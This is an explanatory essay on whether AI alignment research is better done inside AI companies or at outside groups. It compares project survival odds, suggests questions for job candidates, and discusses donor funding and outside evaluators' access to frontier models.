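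### Should alignment research be inside companies or outside?

Alignment research can make sense inside or outside an AI company, depending on what the research needs and how long it takes. A researcher who wants to change how a company trains its newest model has to work inside that company or closely with people who do. Outside researchers can study open-weight models, but they can't install a safeguard in Gemini or stop a training run.

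Long projects are riskier inside a company that reorganises often. To use invented rates, if an internal team had a 20% chance each year of losing its computing power or being broken up, it would have an 80% chance of avoiding both for one year but only about a 33% chance of avoiding them for five. An outside group with a 5% chance each year of losing its funding would have a 95% chance of keeping it for one year and about a 77% chance of keeping it for five.

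| Length of project | Chance of finishing inside | Chance of finishing outside | How much more valuable the inside project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 80% | 95% | About 1.2 times |
| Five years | 33% | 77% | About 2.4 times |

Access to the newest models could easily make a one-year project 1.2 times as valuable. It is less certain to make a five-year project 2.4 times as valuable, especially if the researchers could do the early stages on open models. Researchers inside a company can reduce the risk of losing their work if the company ends the project by publishing usable results along the way, so that someone else can continue it.

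People considering a job on an internal alignment team should ask for specific answers before they accept. A promise of 20% of computing time means little unless the company states the total and when the team will get its share. It is better to ask how much computing time the team requested last quarter and how much it received. Candidates should also find out who can block a paper, whether their contract restricts criticism after they leave, and which outside researchers they may talk to. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors, which would help staff raise concerns and companies protect secrets.

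Donors can probably do more good by funding work that companies have less commercial reason to pay for themselves, such as theory about much more capable systems, attempts to repeat the companies' own experiments, and research that might embarrass them. Companies already have reasons to pay for making current models obey instructions. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, so a $10 million grant would add almost nothing to its budget. The same grant could pay for a small outside team for several years.

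Outside groups need access as well as money. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model designs with them. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. These arrangements are much better than studying only public models. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and an evaluator who needs permission to return next year has a reason to soften their criticism. Donors can reduce this problem by funding evaluators, so they don't also depend on the company for income, and by supporting laws that guarantee access.

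Donors could also prepare for the next team to break up. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it reassigned about 25 people with rare experience. An outside institute with money and a few months of computing time could have offered some of them a way to continue their work. That would cost much less than building a new team from scratch, and the institute wouldn't have to predict which company would reorganise next.
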